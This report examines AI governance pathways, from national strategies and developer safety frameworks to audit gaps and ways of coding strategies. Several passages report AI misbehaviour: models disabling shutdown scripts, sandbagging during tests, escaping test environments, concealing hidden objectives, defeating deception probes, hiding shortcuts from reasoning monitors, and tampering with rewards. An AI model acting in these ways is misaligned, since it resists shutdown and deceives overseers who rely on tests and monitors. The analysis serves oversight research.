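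Half a year after the AI Action Plan was published, the House Science Committee's *AI Action Plan Hearing Charter* (2026) still asked how the White House was coordinating the agencies and what obstacles they might face.

China's closest equivalent is a technical framework from TC260, the national standards committee for cybersecurity. Version 2.0, published in September 2025, added principles for grading risks, according to SESEC's *TC260 Published AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0*. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) found that contributors included leading research labs and companies such as Alibaba and Huawei. TC260 released version 3.0 on 14 September 2026, according to Xinhua's *《人工智能安全治理框架3.0》发布* (2026).

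The new version, TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026), describes a pathway from AI to harm in more detail than the American plan does. Developers and users give AI agents, systems that carry out tasks on their own, access to networks, programs and files. If the limits on an agent's behaviour, its isolation from other systems and the live monitoring are all inadequate, a mistake in its reasoning can lead directly to a real action, such as attacking another computer system. TC260 adds that some models have reportedly disabled shutdown scripts, hidden their abilities during tests, or broken out of a test environment and into real systems. This explanation scores 2, and would score 3 if TC260 named the reports so that readers could check them.

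TC260 explains less about how its measures would prevent the harm. Its principles are to grade each risk by the setting, the system's level of intelligence and the scale of use, and then match the controls to the grade. It divides responsibility among developers, service providers and users, and mentions government supervision, self-regulation and public oversight. It doesn't explain why a company in a hurry would comply. In China Daily's *Safety framework covering AI agent risks necessary* (2026), the law professor Wen Yuheng suggests two reasons: regulators may use the framework as a benchmark even though it is not mandatory, and companies that follow it will win users' trust more easily. Both mechanisms are plausible, but the scoring sheet counts only what a government has published.

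The table scores one link from each pathway: how AI would cause the harm, and how the measure would change what someone does.

| Measure | AI to harm | Measure to changed behaviour | Power over a deployment |
|---|---|---|---|
| US: testing frontier models | 1 | 0 | None for the testers |
| US: interpretability and control research | 1 | 1 | None |
| US: screening DNA orders | 1 | 2 | None, but suppliers can refuse an order |
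| China: graded controls on agents | 2 | 1 | None in the framework itself |

The low scores partly reflect what the documents are for. AGORA's *2025 AI Action Plan*, an entry in a database of AI policies, classifies the American plan as applying mainly to government, so the plan gives companies few duties. The Chinese framework is aimed at companies but relies on other rules to bind them. Casper and colleagues credited China with a model registration requirement as early as February 2025, and registration gives officials a chance to hold a product back.

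### What a developer's safety framework requires

When a government leaves deployment decisions to companies, much depends on the companies' own rules. At a 2024 summit in Seoul, leading developers promised to publish safety frameworks setting out how they will assess and limit severe risks from their models. *The 2025 OpenAI Preparedness Framework does not guarantee any AI risk mitigation* (Coggins, Saeri and colleagues, 2025) examines how much OpenAI's framework commits the company to do.

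Coggins and colleagues take their method from affordance theory, the study of which actions an object makes possible and for whom. For example, a speed bump discourages fast driving, and a locked gate refuses entry. A policy can likewise allow, encourage, discourage, request, demand or refuse an action, but only demands and refusals cannot be bypassed. Coggins and colleagues used these terms to code the April 2025 version of OpenAI's framework for three decision-makers: the chief executive, an internal Safety Advisory Group, and the board's Safety and Security Committee. They also compared the risks the framework covers with the 24 categories in the MIT AI Risk Repository, a catalogue of risks from the research literature.

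OpenAI's framework requests evaluations of a model's capabilities in biological and chemical weapons, cybersecurity, and AI that improves itself. An advisory group reviews the results and recommends safeguards if the capabilities reach the "High" or "Critical" level. The chief executive can accept or reject the recommendations, or decide without the group. The board's committee can ask for reports, and the board can reverse a decision. OpenAI may also lower its safeguards if a competitor releases a similarly dangerous model, but it must announce the change, judge that the change does not meaningfully raise the overall risk of severe harm, and stay more protective than the competitor.

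All three questions about a safety measure therefore have clear answers in the framework, and everyone named in those answers is inside the company. The advisory group and the chief executive must act, based on the company's own tests, and the chief executive and the board can stop a release.

Coggins and colleagues conclude that OpenAI's framework doesn't guarantee any risk mitigation. That is a fair reading of the text, but part of the result follows from their method. They argue that the framework can't demand anything because it is "materially nothing more than a PDF file", but the same would be true of any written policy, including a statute. They also say that it "encourages" the release of models with "Medium" capabilities. OpenAI had dropped that label because it played no part in its decisions, and dropping it allows such releases but doesn't encourage them. The 21 risk categories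 that OpenAI doesn't prioritise for evaluation include toxic content and environmental harm, which a framework for severe risks was never meant to cover.

Coggins and colleagues cite a May 2024 announcement for their outdated claim that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, co-leads the board's safety committee. That September, OpenAI announced that the committee would become an independent body under Zico Kolter, a computer scientist, without Altman as a member.

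The study notes that it covers only one version of one company's framework. It examines the framework's wording, not the company's conduct, and a chief executive who is allowed to override every recommendation might never do so. But outsiders can't rely on restraint that the text doesn't require, and the wording matters more once a law refers to the framework.

### From publication to lower risk

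Three American states legally require large developers to have safety frameworks. *New York RAISE Act* (from the news site The Paypers, November 2026) summarises the laws, and *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (from the law firm Morrison Foerster, July 2026) describes the Illinois audits.

| Law | In force from | Duties besides publishing a framework |
|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | January 2026 | Report incidents within 15 days; protect whistleblowers |
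| New York, RAISE Act | January 2027 | Report critical safety incidents within 72 hours |
| Illinois, SB 315 | January 2027 | Undergo yearly independent audits from 2028 |

None of these duties makes a model safer directly. The pathway runs through other people:

company publishes its framework → outsiders find a weakness or a breach → they make it costly for the company → company changes its tests, safeguards or releases → less harm.

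The California Report comes closest to a theory of change for such laws, although it does not endorse any particular bill. It cites the tobacco industry, which suppressed independent research, and energy companies, whose internal documents described the risks of climate change. From these cases it concludes that governments should use companies' expertise but have others verify the companies' claims. Casper and colleagues add a mechanism for the third step. Once a company has written down a danger, a court can later ask why it did nothing. Lawyers often advise companies to avoid creating such records, so a voluntary system will produce too few of them. Given both arguments, the step from exposure to a cost scores 2.

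SB 53 allows fines of up to $1 million per violation, including when a company fails to follow its own framework. This gives companies a reason to promise little in their frameworks. If a framework lets the chief executive override any recommendation, an override doesn't violate it, and a cautious lawyer will prefer "may" to "must". Paz (2025), in *From Educational Analytics to AI Governance*, argues that companies routinely adapt to rules in this way, so that they comply for show while the underlying risk stays the same. Paz's data concern engineering students who drop out of university, so the argument about AI companies is an analogy.

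The Illinois audits should help outsiders find breaches, because an auditor can ask for test records and check whether the company did what it promised. Under a pure disclosure law, readers see only what the company chose to write. But following a weak framework doesn't make a model safe, so much depends on whether auditors can also judge the framework itself. An incident report comes after the incident, and a yearly audit may come after several models have been released and replaced. Both can prevent a repeat, but that is of limited use if the first event is a catastrophe.

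An earlier Californian bill, SB 1047, would also have required safety determinations by third parties and a way to shut a model down, but the governor vetoed it in 2024. Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Behavioural Assurance Cannot Verify the Safety Claims Governance Now Demands*, say that SB 53 kept the claims about catastrophic risk and dropped the means of checking them. They are wrong to list civil penalties among the losses, because SB 53 has its own, but they are right that SB 53 does not require anyone outside the company to confirm that a model is safe.

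*Improving governance outcomes through AI documentation* (Winecoff and Bogen, 2024) reviewed 37 proposed formats for documenting AI data, models and systems, and 22 papers that contained evidence from practice. It identified four theories of change: documentation might inform the people who later use a system, help teams discuss its risks, prompt developers to think about ethics, or improve development and governance generally. The review found limited direct evidence that documentation leads to better governance. For about 70% of the formats, the only test had been to fill them in for an example.

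One study in the review tested the ethical theory with practitioners who worked on a dataset. Those who had documentation were more likely to raise ethical problems unprompted, but many of the others saw similar problems when a researcher asked. The pathway failed at the next step, because both groups struggled to turn their concerns into a plan of action.

Other studies found that staff short of time copied text from old documents or left questions blank. Fewer than 30% of public model cards, short fact sheets about AI models, contained evaluation results. Winecoff and Bogen report that organisations rarely prioritise documentation unless a regulator or client asks for it. That supports making documentation a legal duty, but the practitioners they describe tended to think more about compliance than about harm. The review mostly concerns ordinary datasets and models, whereas frameworks for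 catastrophic risk may get more attention from senior managers and the press.

### Behavioural tests and hidden properties

Published frameworks and audits rely heavily on behavioural tests, in which evaluators give a model tasks and record what it does. These tests can show that a model has a dangerous ability, but Seth and Sankarapu argue that the tests cannot rule out a hidden objective, because a model that conceals one during the test leaves the same record as a model without one.

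Their argument can be put in numbers. Suppose an evaluator thinks there is a 5% chance that a model has a hidden objective. A model without one always passes the test. If a model with one also always passes, a pass tells the evaluator nothing and the estimate stays at 5%. If it gives itself away 40% of the time, a pass lowers the estimate to

(0.05 × 0.6) ÷ (0.05 × 0.6 + 0.95) ≈ 3%.

So a behavioural test is worthless against perfect concealment and only weak against imperfect concealment. The test cannot measure how good a model is at concealment, and more capable models may well be better at it.

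Seth and Sankarapu use the term "audit gap" for the difference between the access needed to check a safety claim and the access that outside evaluators have. They looked for this gap in 21 laws, guidelines and other governance documents. None of their seven main cases gave outsiders enough access to check every kind of claim. Singapore's AI Verify, a testing scheme with specific checks for specific claims, came closest.

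These ratings are less certain than they look. Seth and Sankarapu checked only four of the 21 documents against the original text, relied on secondary sources for the other 17, and had to judge what each document implicitly requires. SB 53 requires companies to publish how they assess catastrophic risk, which is weaker than requiring proof that no risk exists, so the audit gap is largest for readers who treat a published assessment as proof.

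Seth and Sankarapu's remedy is to examine the model's internal activity as well. One method is a linear probe, a simple classifier that tries to detect deception from that activity. In one experiment they cite, probes caught 95–99% of deceptive answers and wrongly flagged 1% of honest ones. But regulators rarely give outsiders the access this requires, and a company could train a model so that the probe classifies its deceptive answers as honest. Seth and Sankarapu therefore suggest a voluntary pilot that combines several kinds of internal evidence, and they accept that it may fail.

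Training can also make a behavioural indicator unreliable. Many current models write out their reasoning before they answer, and safety staff read it for signs of problems. Suppose a developer penalises a model during training whenever its reasoning mentions a shortcut, such as gaming a test instead of solving the task. Before the penalty, the model takes shortcuts in 30 of every 100 tasks and mentions them in 20 of those 30. Afterwards, it still takes shortcuts in 30 tasks but mentions them in only 5.

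Anyone who tracked only the mentions would report a 75% improvement, and an auditor would confirm the figure. But the model would be taking as many shortcuts as before, and the number it didn't mention would have risen from 10 to 25. A disclosure law could reward the same mistake if regulators judged companies by how seldom their models' reasoning contains anything alarming.

### Acting on incomplete evidence

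Few AI safety measures can reach a score of 3 on both pathways today. Some politicians and researchers conclude that governments should wait for better evidence before they impose strict rules. When he vetoed SB 1047, California's governor said the state's approach must rest on empirical evidence. Martin Casado, an investor at Andreessen Horowitz, wants new rules only once people understand the marginal risk. In a 2024 article, seventeen researchers, including Bommasani, argued that "highly committal policy" should meet a high standard of evidence. There is a good case for this view, because a rule aimed at the wrong link costs money and takes attention from real dangers, and governments seldom repeal rules quickly.

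Casper and colleagues discuss these examples and reply that the available evidence is skewed. Companies choose what to disclose. When Microsoft's Bing chatbot began to threaten users in 2023, the company fixed the problem but never published a report on the causes. Researchers also study what is easy to measure, and many depend on industry money. Tobacco and fossil fuel companies delayed regulation for years by calling for more research.

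Casper and colleagues base their main argument on a distinction between two kinds of rule. Substantive rules limit what developers may do with AI, and process rules limit how they do it, for instance by requiring them to register models, assess risks or report incidents. They argue that ignorance can be a reason to postpone a substantive rule but is a reason to adopt process rules, because these produce the missing information. They list 15 process measures. In February 2025 they found nine fully in place in the European Union and one each in the United States and the United Kingdom.

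They treat the downsides of process rules as negligible, and this is the weakest part of their case. Winecoff and Bogen's review shows that rushed documentation can misinform the people who rely on it, which is worse than being useless. A process rule also needs a theory of change, because more reports won't reduce risk if nobody has the time, skill or authority to use them.

The two sides agree more than they appear to in the quotations. Bommasani co-wrote the 2024 article and was later a lead writer of the California Report, which recommends disclosure partly because it would generate evidence. The remaining dispute is mostly about rules that would stop or delay a model. Requiring observed harm before adopting such rules is hard to defend, because governments could then never use them to prevent the first disaster of its kind. That objection does not apply to requiring a stated mechanism,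 because a government can explain how a harm would happen, and how its measure would prevent it, before anyone has been hurt.

A rough calculation shows why that demand is reasonable. A measure that costs $50 million a year pays for itself if it lowers the yearly chance of a $100 billion disaster by

$50 million ÷ $100 billion = 0.05 percentage points.

This threshold is low, which explains why many people would act on weak evidence. But if the disaster is large enough, the same calculation would justify almost any measure, including a useless one. A sceptic can reasonably ask which link in the pathway produces the 0.05 points.

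### Evidence on loss of control

The disagreement is sharpest over loss of control, in which developers can no longer reliably predict or steer an AI system. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (Uuk, Koivula and colleagues, 2026) reviews 19 studies of eight properties that could contribute to loss of control, such as strategic deception, self-preservation and the ability to self-replicate. Three of the authors independently judged whether each study measured the intended property, whether it covered all of that property, and whether its results would apply outside the laboratory.

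Their overall verdict was "weakly plausible". They stress that this describes the quality and direction of the evidence and is not an estimate of probability. Six of the eight properties received the same rating. The evidence on self-copying was contradictory, and the evidence on situational awareness, a model's knowledge of itself and its situation, leaned against it. Deception had the broadest support, with seven assessments, but many of the experiments used artificial prompts. No study scored highly on whether its results would hold in real use.

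Uuk and colleagues acknowledge that their selection of studies could have made the evidence look stronger than it is, because influential papers tend to report striking results. Three of them work for the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on AI risk, so a cautious verdict from them is more credible. However, the review covers AI systems only up to mid-2025, and models have become much more capable since. TC260 mentions cases in which models broke out of test environments and into real systems. This is the kind of evidence the review found lacking, but TC260 gives too few details to assess it.

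Some leading researchers consider the risk high. Paul Christiano, a pioneer of training AI with human feedback, has long warned that training may reward models for scoring well instead of for helping people, and that capable models could learn to exploit flaws in the grading. Geoffrey Hinton, whose work on neural networks underlies modern AI, left Google in 2023 to speak freely about the dangers. He has warned that people may be unable to control systems more intelligent than themselves.

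These researchers and the review can both be right, because Christiano and Hinton are judging how likely an event is, while Uuk and colleagues were grading the experiments. A judgement of likelihood can also draw on theory and the speed of progress. The mechanism Christiano describes is one of the eight properties, called "reward hacking". Two studies supported it, and in one line of evidence models went from simple cheating to tampering with their own reward. This happened rarely, and nobody had confirmed that it would arise under natural conditions. Many further steps also separate tampering with a reward in an experiment from a takeover.

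Better experiments may not settle whether a model would escape human control, because a fully realistic test would have to give it a real chance to escape, which no responsible laboratory would do. Uuk and colleagues therefore warn regulators against applying one standard of evidence to every risk, since the evidence for loss of control will tend to look weaker than the evidence for simpler dangers, even when the risk is just as serious. They see the weak evidence as a reason to invest in better evaluation, but not as a reason to dismiss the risk or to be alarmed about it in the short term.

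The steps by which a measure is meant to reduce harm are much easier to test. Casper and colleagues want developers to document how they would shut a model down. A government could go further and hold a drill in which an official asks a company to withdraw a model. It could then record who had the authority to agree, how long the withdrawal took, and whether any copies were still running the next day.

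## Counting missing mechanisms across many strategies

The strategies of Canada, the UK, the US and China all leave out mechanisms, but four of the 95 or more countries with a strategy are too few to show how common the problem is. As of December 2026, no study appears to have gone through many strategies and recorded, for each promise, whether the government explains why its actions should work.

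*Conditional Endorsement* describes national strategies as "rarely outlining specified mechanisms" for public skills and inclusion. It cites two earlier papers but gives no figure, so "rarely" could mean one strategy in twenty or one in three. Existing counts cover things that are easier to recognise in a text, such as topics, goals, targets and budgets.

### Topics and policy measures

Most large comparisons count what strategies discuss. *The state's role in governing artificial intelligence* covers 31 strategies, using both close reading and topic modelling, a statistical method that groups words that tend to appear in the same documents. Topic modelling ignores word order, so it treats "skills create jobs" and "jobs create skills" as the same. It can show that a government writes about employment, but not what the government thinks will create jobs.

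A close reading of a single strategy can better identify missing mechanisms. In *Education-Centered Critical Policy Analysis of AI*, Nyaaba, Bugri and colleagues (2026) examined Ghana's strategy for 2025 to 2035, which promises AI literacy and skills for young people. They found little on how teachers would learn to teach the subject, how lessons would build on each other from year to year, or how schools would assess pupils. These are gaps in the causal pathway, since pupils can hardly become AI-literate at school if their teachers are not. But one strategy can't show how common such gaps are, and the larger studies that Nyaaba and colleagues cite, of 24 and 50 strategies, looked at which educational aims governments emphasise.

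Faveri and Bhasin published the largest sample, of 74 strategies, in August 2026. They read the strategies to draw up a list of codes, then reread them all, marking each code as present or absent and copying each supporting passage into a spreadsheet. Updated strategies count separately, so the 74 documents come from fewer than 74 countries. Because goals and approaches are separate codes, a strategy can be marked as having both without connecting them.

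A few of the codes come close to recording a link. For goals such as becoming an AI leader, 56 strategies received the code "Through Research and Development" and 49 received "Through Skills". If the codes mean what their names suggest, about three quarters of the strategies state that research will help achieve a goal. That statement alone would score 1 on the scoring sheet used for Canada, the score for an assertion without a reason. The figures don't show how many governments also gave a reason.

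Some strategies at least begin to describe a mechanism. Faveri and Bhasin mention that Bangladesh and Israel describe automation as a way to free public employees for more valuable work. These passages are counted the same as a bare promise to automate. Anyone who wants to count mechanisms could start with the spreadsheet of copied passages, since much of the searching is already done.

Azin and Zandhessami (2025), in *Strategic Alignment Patterns in National AI Policies*, come closest to coding the connection between goals and policy instruments. They mapped each strategy's goals against its instruments, using data from the OECD's policy database. In the most coherent strategies, governments backed their goals for economic competitiveness with substantial funding for innovation. A common weakness was setting ethical goals without matching regulation.

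A good match of this kind means that the government chose a suitable type of tool, not that anyone explained how the tool would work. Research grants suit the goal of competitiveness, for example, but they add nothing if the firms that get them would have done the same research anyway. The study also can't support a percentage, because Azin and Zandhessami give their sample only as "15-20" strategies.

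### Targets and indicators

Heumann and Zahn's *Benchmarking National AI Strategies* (2018) was one of the first attempts to check strategies for measurable goals. They wrote it for a Berlin think tank in the month Germany adopted its own strategy. They read six prominent documents, from China, the US, the UK, France, Finland and the European Union, and looked for two kinds of indicator. Input indicators describe what a government will do or spend. They use "output indicators" for anything the strategy should achieve, including what this report calls outcomes.

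All six documents had input indicators, many of them vague. Only China and the UK set quantitative targets for results. China aimed for its AI industry to contribute around €1.3 trillion to the economy by 2030, and the UK aimed for 2,000 government-funded doctoral students in AI by 2025. The Finnish working group noted that someone would need to develop indicators.

Heumann and Zahn caution that they wrote a short discussion paper, not a comprehensive study, but they offer two explanations for the gaps. Most of the documents defined AI very broadly or not at all, which made it impossible to say how many more AI researchers or start-ups a country should have. They also argue that governments used these early strategies mainly as communication tools, to get ministries and the public thinking about AI. A missing mechanism is easier to excuse in such a document than in a strategy backed by billions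 of dollars, such as Canada's.

Pelissari and colleagues made a more systematic comparison to help with the revision of Brazil's strategy. They selected 13 countries for their leadership in AI, region or similarity to Brazil. South Africa had no strategy, so they searched the other 12 countries' strategies for 56 indicators proposed by a Brazilian research organisation, then sorted the countries into three groups.

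| Use of indicators | Countries | Number |
|---|---|---|
| Relies on them systematically | Argentina, Canada, Germany, Mexico, South Korea | 5 |
| Plans to define them | France, India, UK | 3 |
| Neither | Australia, Chile, China, US | 4 |

Most of the 56 indicators appeared in few strategies or none. Pelissari and colleagues kept the more common ones, added others from the five leading strategies, and ended up with 30 that seemed feasible to collect. These include the number of companies using AI, the number of AI patents and public investment in research.

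They then matched the 30 indicators to the nine themes of Brazil's strategy. Every theme had at least one indicator, although public security had only one. Three indicators fitted none of the themes: revenue from AI products, the number of young research groups and the number of large computing centres. The researchers treat such mismatches as possible blind spots in the strategy. They had considered checking each indicator against each of Brazil's actions, but decided that making at least 1,350 comparisons by hand would be impractical. Their matching therefore shows which themes Brazil could track, but not whether any particular action would change the indicators.

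The two studies contradict each other on China. Pelissari and colleagues write that its 2017 plan contains no quantitative metrics, but Heumann and Zahn took a €1.3 trillion target from the same plan. Heumann and Zahn are right, since the plan gives values for the AI industry in 2020, 2025 and 2030. The studies also differ on the UK, but only because Heumann and Zahn read a 2018 agreement between the government and the AI industry, while Pelissari and colleagues read the later national strategy.

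For France and India, Pelissari and colleagues also counted actions for which they could easily imagine an indicator. That was reasonable because they wanted ideas for Brazil. The same rule would ruin a count of mechanisms, since an informed reader can imagine a mechanism for almost any policy. If careful researchers can disagree about whether a plan contains numbers, they will disagree more often about whether it contains an explanation.

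### Argentina's seventy indicators

Argentina's 2019 plan shows how little indicators reveal about mechanisms. It has 43 objectives, 79 actions and more than 70 indicators, making it one of the best-equipped strategies in the sample. The indicators include the computing power available in the country and the numbers of interdisciplinary AI laboratories, new AI degree courses and scholarship holders specialising in AI. Pelissari and colleagues point out that the plan doesn't specify where the data would come from.

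Even if the data existed and the number of new degree courses rose from 5 to 25, we couldn't tell from the increase whether the graduates found domestic jobs that used their training. Rwanda's count of trained professionals has the same limitation.

A mechanism linking courses to productivity might read: "Firms that now turn down AI projects for lack of staff will take them on, because graduates will be available at wages these firms can pay." A researcher could test this invented claim by asking firms why they turn projects down. It also suggests a better indicator, the share of graduates who work for Argentine firms two years after their degree. Without a mechanism to guide their choice of indicator, governments tend to measure whatever is easy to count.

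A government can also explain a mechanism well and attach no indicator to it, as the American plan does for screening DNA orders. A strategy with 70 indicators may therefore explain fewer mechanisms than one with no indicators, so counting indicators is not a substitute for counting mechanisms.

### What the audit offices found

The broadest recent evidence from governments is EUROSAI's *Parallel Audit on AI* (2026), which Israel's State Comptroller coordinated. Twelve members of EUROSAI, the association of Europe's state audit offices, took part: Albania, Estonia, France, Israel, Italy, Latvia, Lithuania, North Macedonia, Poland, Romania, Slovakia and Switzerland. Between May 2024 and December 2025 they worked through more than 92 shared questions. Some answers were yes or no, some were numbers, and some were written responses, which the coordinators grouped under common terms. Several of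 the offices, including the French court of auditors, also published separate audits of their own government's AI policy.

EUROSAI reports most results as percentages, but not every office could answer every question, and some percentages are based on very few replies. The table therefore gives the number of governments instead. For project evaluation, four of nine is the count that fits the published 44%.

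| Finding | Governments | Replies |
|---|---|---|
| Has an approved strategy dedicated to AI | 6 | 12 |
| Has goals or indicators for skills | 9 | 11 |
| Has goals or indicators for AI adoption and its impact | 8 | 11 |
| Has a clearly defined AI budget | 5 | 11 |
| Has a way to evaluate the results of AI projects | 4 | 9 |
| Reports productivity gains from AI in government | 7 | 9 |

EUROSAI reports that seven of twelve countries (58%) have a dedicated strategy, but it counts Albania, which was still drafting one. A single reply changes a result by 8 percentage points when twelve offices answer and by 17 when only six do. The twelve offices also volunteered, so their results can't represent Europe as a whole.

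If the same nine governments answered both questions in the last two rows of the table, at least three reported productivity gains without having any way to evaluate their projects. Of the six that named the measures they use for AI projects, five track productivity or workload, but only two track service quality and only two track system accuracy. A government that tracks only workload could report success even if the public gets worse decisions.

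The goals and indicators partly support EUROSAI's view that governments are moving from broad visions to planning for results. The adoption measures include outcomes, namely less manual work and the share of small firms that use AI, but the skills measures are mostly outputs, such as the number of graduates and trainees.

The auditors didn't report how many strategies explain why an action should work, but they did collect information about an important assumption, that skilled people will be available. Eleven of the twelve governments named a shortage of them as a barrier to using AI in the public sector. Any pathway that depends on hiring AI specialists is therefore likely to fail at the hiring step unless the government explains where they will come from.

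There is less evidence from outside Europe. According to the OECD's *AI governance in Africa*, the monitoring mechanisms that governments need to carry out their AI strategies are "still emerging in most countries". These mechanisms are arrangements for checking progress, such as a committee or a yearly report, so searching for the word "mechanism" would be a poor way to find causal explanations.

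### How to count mechanisms properly

A proper count would start with a list of every national AI strategy published by a fixed date. The list would cover fewer than a hundred countries, so researchers could include them all. If they need a sample, they should draw it at random within groups defined by region, income and year of publication. *An Evaluation Framework for National AI Regulation* offers good rules for recording where researchers searched, which documents they included, what they couldn't find and when they stopped. Its eight jurisdictions were deliberately chosen for contrast, so it rightly makes no claim about how common anything is worldwide.

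Next, the researchers would extract the claims. A claim is a promised outcome together with the actions meant to produce it, such as free courses that will raise productivity. Two people would do this separately, because a team that picks only the vaguest promises will find few mechanisms. The researchers would then draw ten claims at random from each strategy, because long strategies contain more claims and could otherwise dominate the total. They would write down the links each claim needs before looking for them in the text.

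Gaikwad, Aragula and colleagues (2026), in *Between Niti and Nyaya*, coded individual passages in 49 documents on AI governance from 19 American states. A North Carolina framework, for example, directs state agencies to notify people whom an AI system may affect, but states that it creates no enforceable right. Recording only whether each document provides for notice would have missed that qualification.

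Gaikwad and colleagues also record "handoffs", which name who must act, by when, and which later law, budget or contract will enforce the commitment. A count of mechanisms could use the same idea. When a ministry writes that a forthcoming plan will explain how a programme works, the coder would note the plan's name and check whether it was ever published.

Coders would then score each link from 0 to 3 on the scoring sheet and record the sentence that justifies the score. Paz suggests two more questions they could add: where and for whom the effect should be weaker, and what evidence would distinguish the government's explanation from a rival one. Few strategies are likely to answer either, but any that do would be worth noting.

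Before the main count, the coders should practise on documents outside the sample, revise any unclear instructions and then make no further changes to them. Two coders would score every link without seeing each other's scores. They would keep a permanent record of these first scores, then discuss their disagreements and pass any they can't resolve to a third person.

The work is manageable for two coders. Ten claims from each of 95 countries, with four links per claim, make 3,800 links, or 7,600 judgements if both coders judge every link. At five minutes per judgement, the coding would take about 630 hours, or eight weeks of full-time work for two people. Finding the documents and extracting the claims would take additional time.

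### Measuring agreement between coders

Suppose two coders have read 50 claims and decided whether each comes with a mechanism. The numbers are invented.

| | Second coder: yes | Second coder: no | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| First coder: yes | 14 | 6 | 20 |
| First coder: no | 4 | 26 | 30 |
| Total | 18 | 32 | 50 |

They agree on 14 + 26 = 40 claims, or 80%. But some of that agreement would occur even if they never read the text. The first coder says yes to 40% of claims and the second to 36%. If they gave those answers at random, they would agree on

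0.40 × 0.36 + 0.60 × 0.64 = 0.528,

or about 53% of claims. Cohen's kappa, a standard measure of agreement, corrects for this:

kappa = (0.80 − 0.528) ÷ (1 − 0.528) ≈ 0.58.

The coders' agreement is 58% of the way from chance to perfect, which is "moderate" by a common rule of thumb. That would be good enough for a pilot, but the coders should find out what they disagree about before they continue. They would probably disagree about whether a strategy explains a link or only asserts it, which was also the difficult point in the Canadian fisheries department's strategy.

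The share of claims with a mechanism is 28% if the coders settle all ten disputed claims as "no" and 48% if they settle them all as "yes". A study should publish the coders' first answers as well as its final figure, because the final figure alone would hide this range.

Kappa also helps when mechanisms are rare, because percentage agreement can then be misleadingly high. Suppose that, out of 50 claims, both coders answer yes to one and no to 41, and each answers yes to four that the other answers no to. They agree on 84% of claims, which looks better than before. But each coder answers no 90% of the time, so chance alone would produce 82% agreement, and kappa is only 0.11. The coders agree that most claims lack a mechanism, but they hardly agree on which claims have one.

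For the full scale from 0 to 3, researchers can use a weighted kappa, which gives more weight to a disagreement between 0 and 3 than to one between 1 and 2.

### Language models as coders

Language models could do much of the reading, including the detailed comparisons that Pelissari and colleagues thought impractical to do by hand. Gaikwad and colleagues already combined coding by a model with human review. A model can also read strategies in dozens of languages.

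The main danger is that a model will supply the missing explanation itself. If asked whether a strategy explains how training leads to productivity, it may answer yes because of what it has learned about training elsewhere. Paraphrasing adds to the risk. In *Conditional Endorsement*, a model rewrote each of the Canadian policies as a self-contained description. That was sensible for a simulation, but in a count of mechanisms, rewriting might add a causal explanation that the government never wrote.

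Researchers should give the model the original text and require an exact quotation for every score above 0. A simple program can check that the quotation appears in the document. A person still has to judge whether the quotation contains a reason, because a model can quote a real sentence and misread it.

Human coders should then check a random sample of the model's answers, including those where it found nothing. Suppose a model scores 1,000 links and finds a mechanism in 300. People check 100 of these and agree with 60. They also check 100 of the other 700 and find 5 mechanisms that the model missed. The best estimate of the true number is

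300 × 0.60 + 700 × 0.05 = 215.

The model's figure of 30% was too high, and the corrected figure is about 22%. Checking only the positive answers would have given 180, which is too low.

The second coder should be a trained person rather than another run of the same model, because two runs may agree almost perfectly by making the same mistakes. Researchers should report kappa between the model and the person separately for each language, since a model that codes English strategies well may do worse with Arabic or Vietnamese ones.

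### What could distort the result

Language is the most visible problem in the existing counts. Faveri and Bhasin left out 11 strategies because they were not in English. They found human rights goals in 23 of the other 74, or 31%. Including the 11 could have put the share between 27% and 40%, depending on how many had such goals. English translations don't fully solve the problem, because a government may translate only a summary and leave the reasoning untranslated.

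Differences between document types may matter even more. Spill's *How countries write their AI futures* groups countries by the content of their AI policies and places the US in a growth-oriented group based on its 2025 AI Action Plan. A set of legislative recommendations from March 2026 would have put it in a different group. A count limited to approved AI strategies would leave out six of the twelve countries in the European audit, some of which may explain their AI programmes well in a general digital strategy. Researchers should record each document's type and report results separately for each type, so that a ten-page statement of principles doesn't seem worse than a hundred-page action plan simply because it is shorter.

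The hardest problem is that a count of public documents will always miss reasoning in unpublished business cases. Interviews can recover some of it. Gaikwad and colleagues spoke to nine members of North Carolina's AI council, some before and some after the state published its plan, and learned how limits on time, staff and knowledge had shaped decisions. But officials may remember their original reasoning differently once they know whether a programme succeeded.

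State audit offices are in a better position because most have a legal right to see internal government papers. In their next joint audit, EUROSAI members could each take ten promises from their government's strategy and score the explanations twice, once from public documents and once from the internal files. Comparing the two scores would show how much of the missing reasoning exists but is unpublished, and how much nobody wrote down.

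## Checking the pathway after the money is spent

A national AI strategy covers the whole country, so there is no control group. Evaluators can sometimes build a comparison within the country, for instance by starting a training course at different times for different teams, but they have to plan this before the programme begins. Governments often commission an evaluation years later, when every eligible firm and university has already had the chance to apply. The evaluator then has to check the pathway link by link, as Weiss proposed, and ask whether something else could explain the result.

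### Contribution analysis

The Canadian evaluator John Mayne, who had worked for the country's Auditor General, proposed a method for this situation around 2000. Mayne called it contribution analysis, because the evaluator asks whether the policy was one of the causes of a change and doesn't try to calculate its exact share. It has six steps:

1. Define the question: which change, which policy, and how firm the answer needs to be.
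2. Write out the theory of change, with its assumptions and anything else that could have produced the same change.
3. Collect the existing evidence on every link, assumption and rival explanation.
4. Assemble the evidence into a "contribution story" and look for its weak points.
5. Collect new evidence on those weak points.
6. Revise the story, and repeat the last steps if it is still weak.

Mayne considers it reasonable to conclude that the policy contributed to the outcome if the theory behind it was plausible, the government carried out the activities, evidence confirms the chain of expected results, and the evaluator has accounted for the other main influences.

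Suppose a ministry gives small firms grants to adopt AI, adoption rises, and the ministry credits the grants. That claim is weaker if adoption was already rising at the same pace before the first grant, or if it rose just as fast in sectors that couldn't apply. It is also weaker if firms with large grants changed no more than firms with small ones, or if owners say they started using AI because a competitor did. None of this evidence requires a strict control group, and any of it could be enough to reject the claim.

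Evidence also differs in how much it should change an evaluator's mind. Say an evaluator starts with even odds that a grant made a project possible. If it did, 90% of recipients would call it essential. If it didn't, 60% would say so anyway, perhaps because they hope for another grant. Hearing "essential" then raises the probability only to

0.9 ÷ (0.9 + 0.6) = 60%.

Board minutes from before the award, recording that the firm had dropped the project for lack of money, would be much stronger evidence. If evaluators could find such minutes in 40% of the cases where the grant mattered and in 5% of the others, finding them would raise the probability to

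0.40 ÷ (0.40 + 0.05) ≈ 89%.

The method has two drawbacks. An evaluator who looks only for confirmation can always tell a contribution story, so the method's reliability depends heavily on how seriously they take the fourth step. The method also doesn't measure the size of the effect, so it can't show whether a policy was worth its cost.

### The evaluation of Canada's second phase

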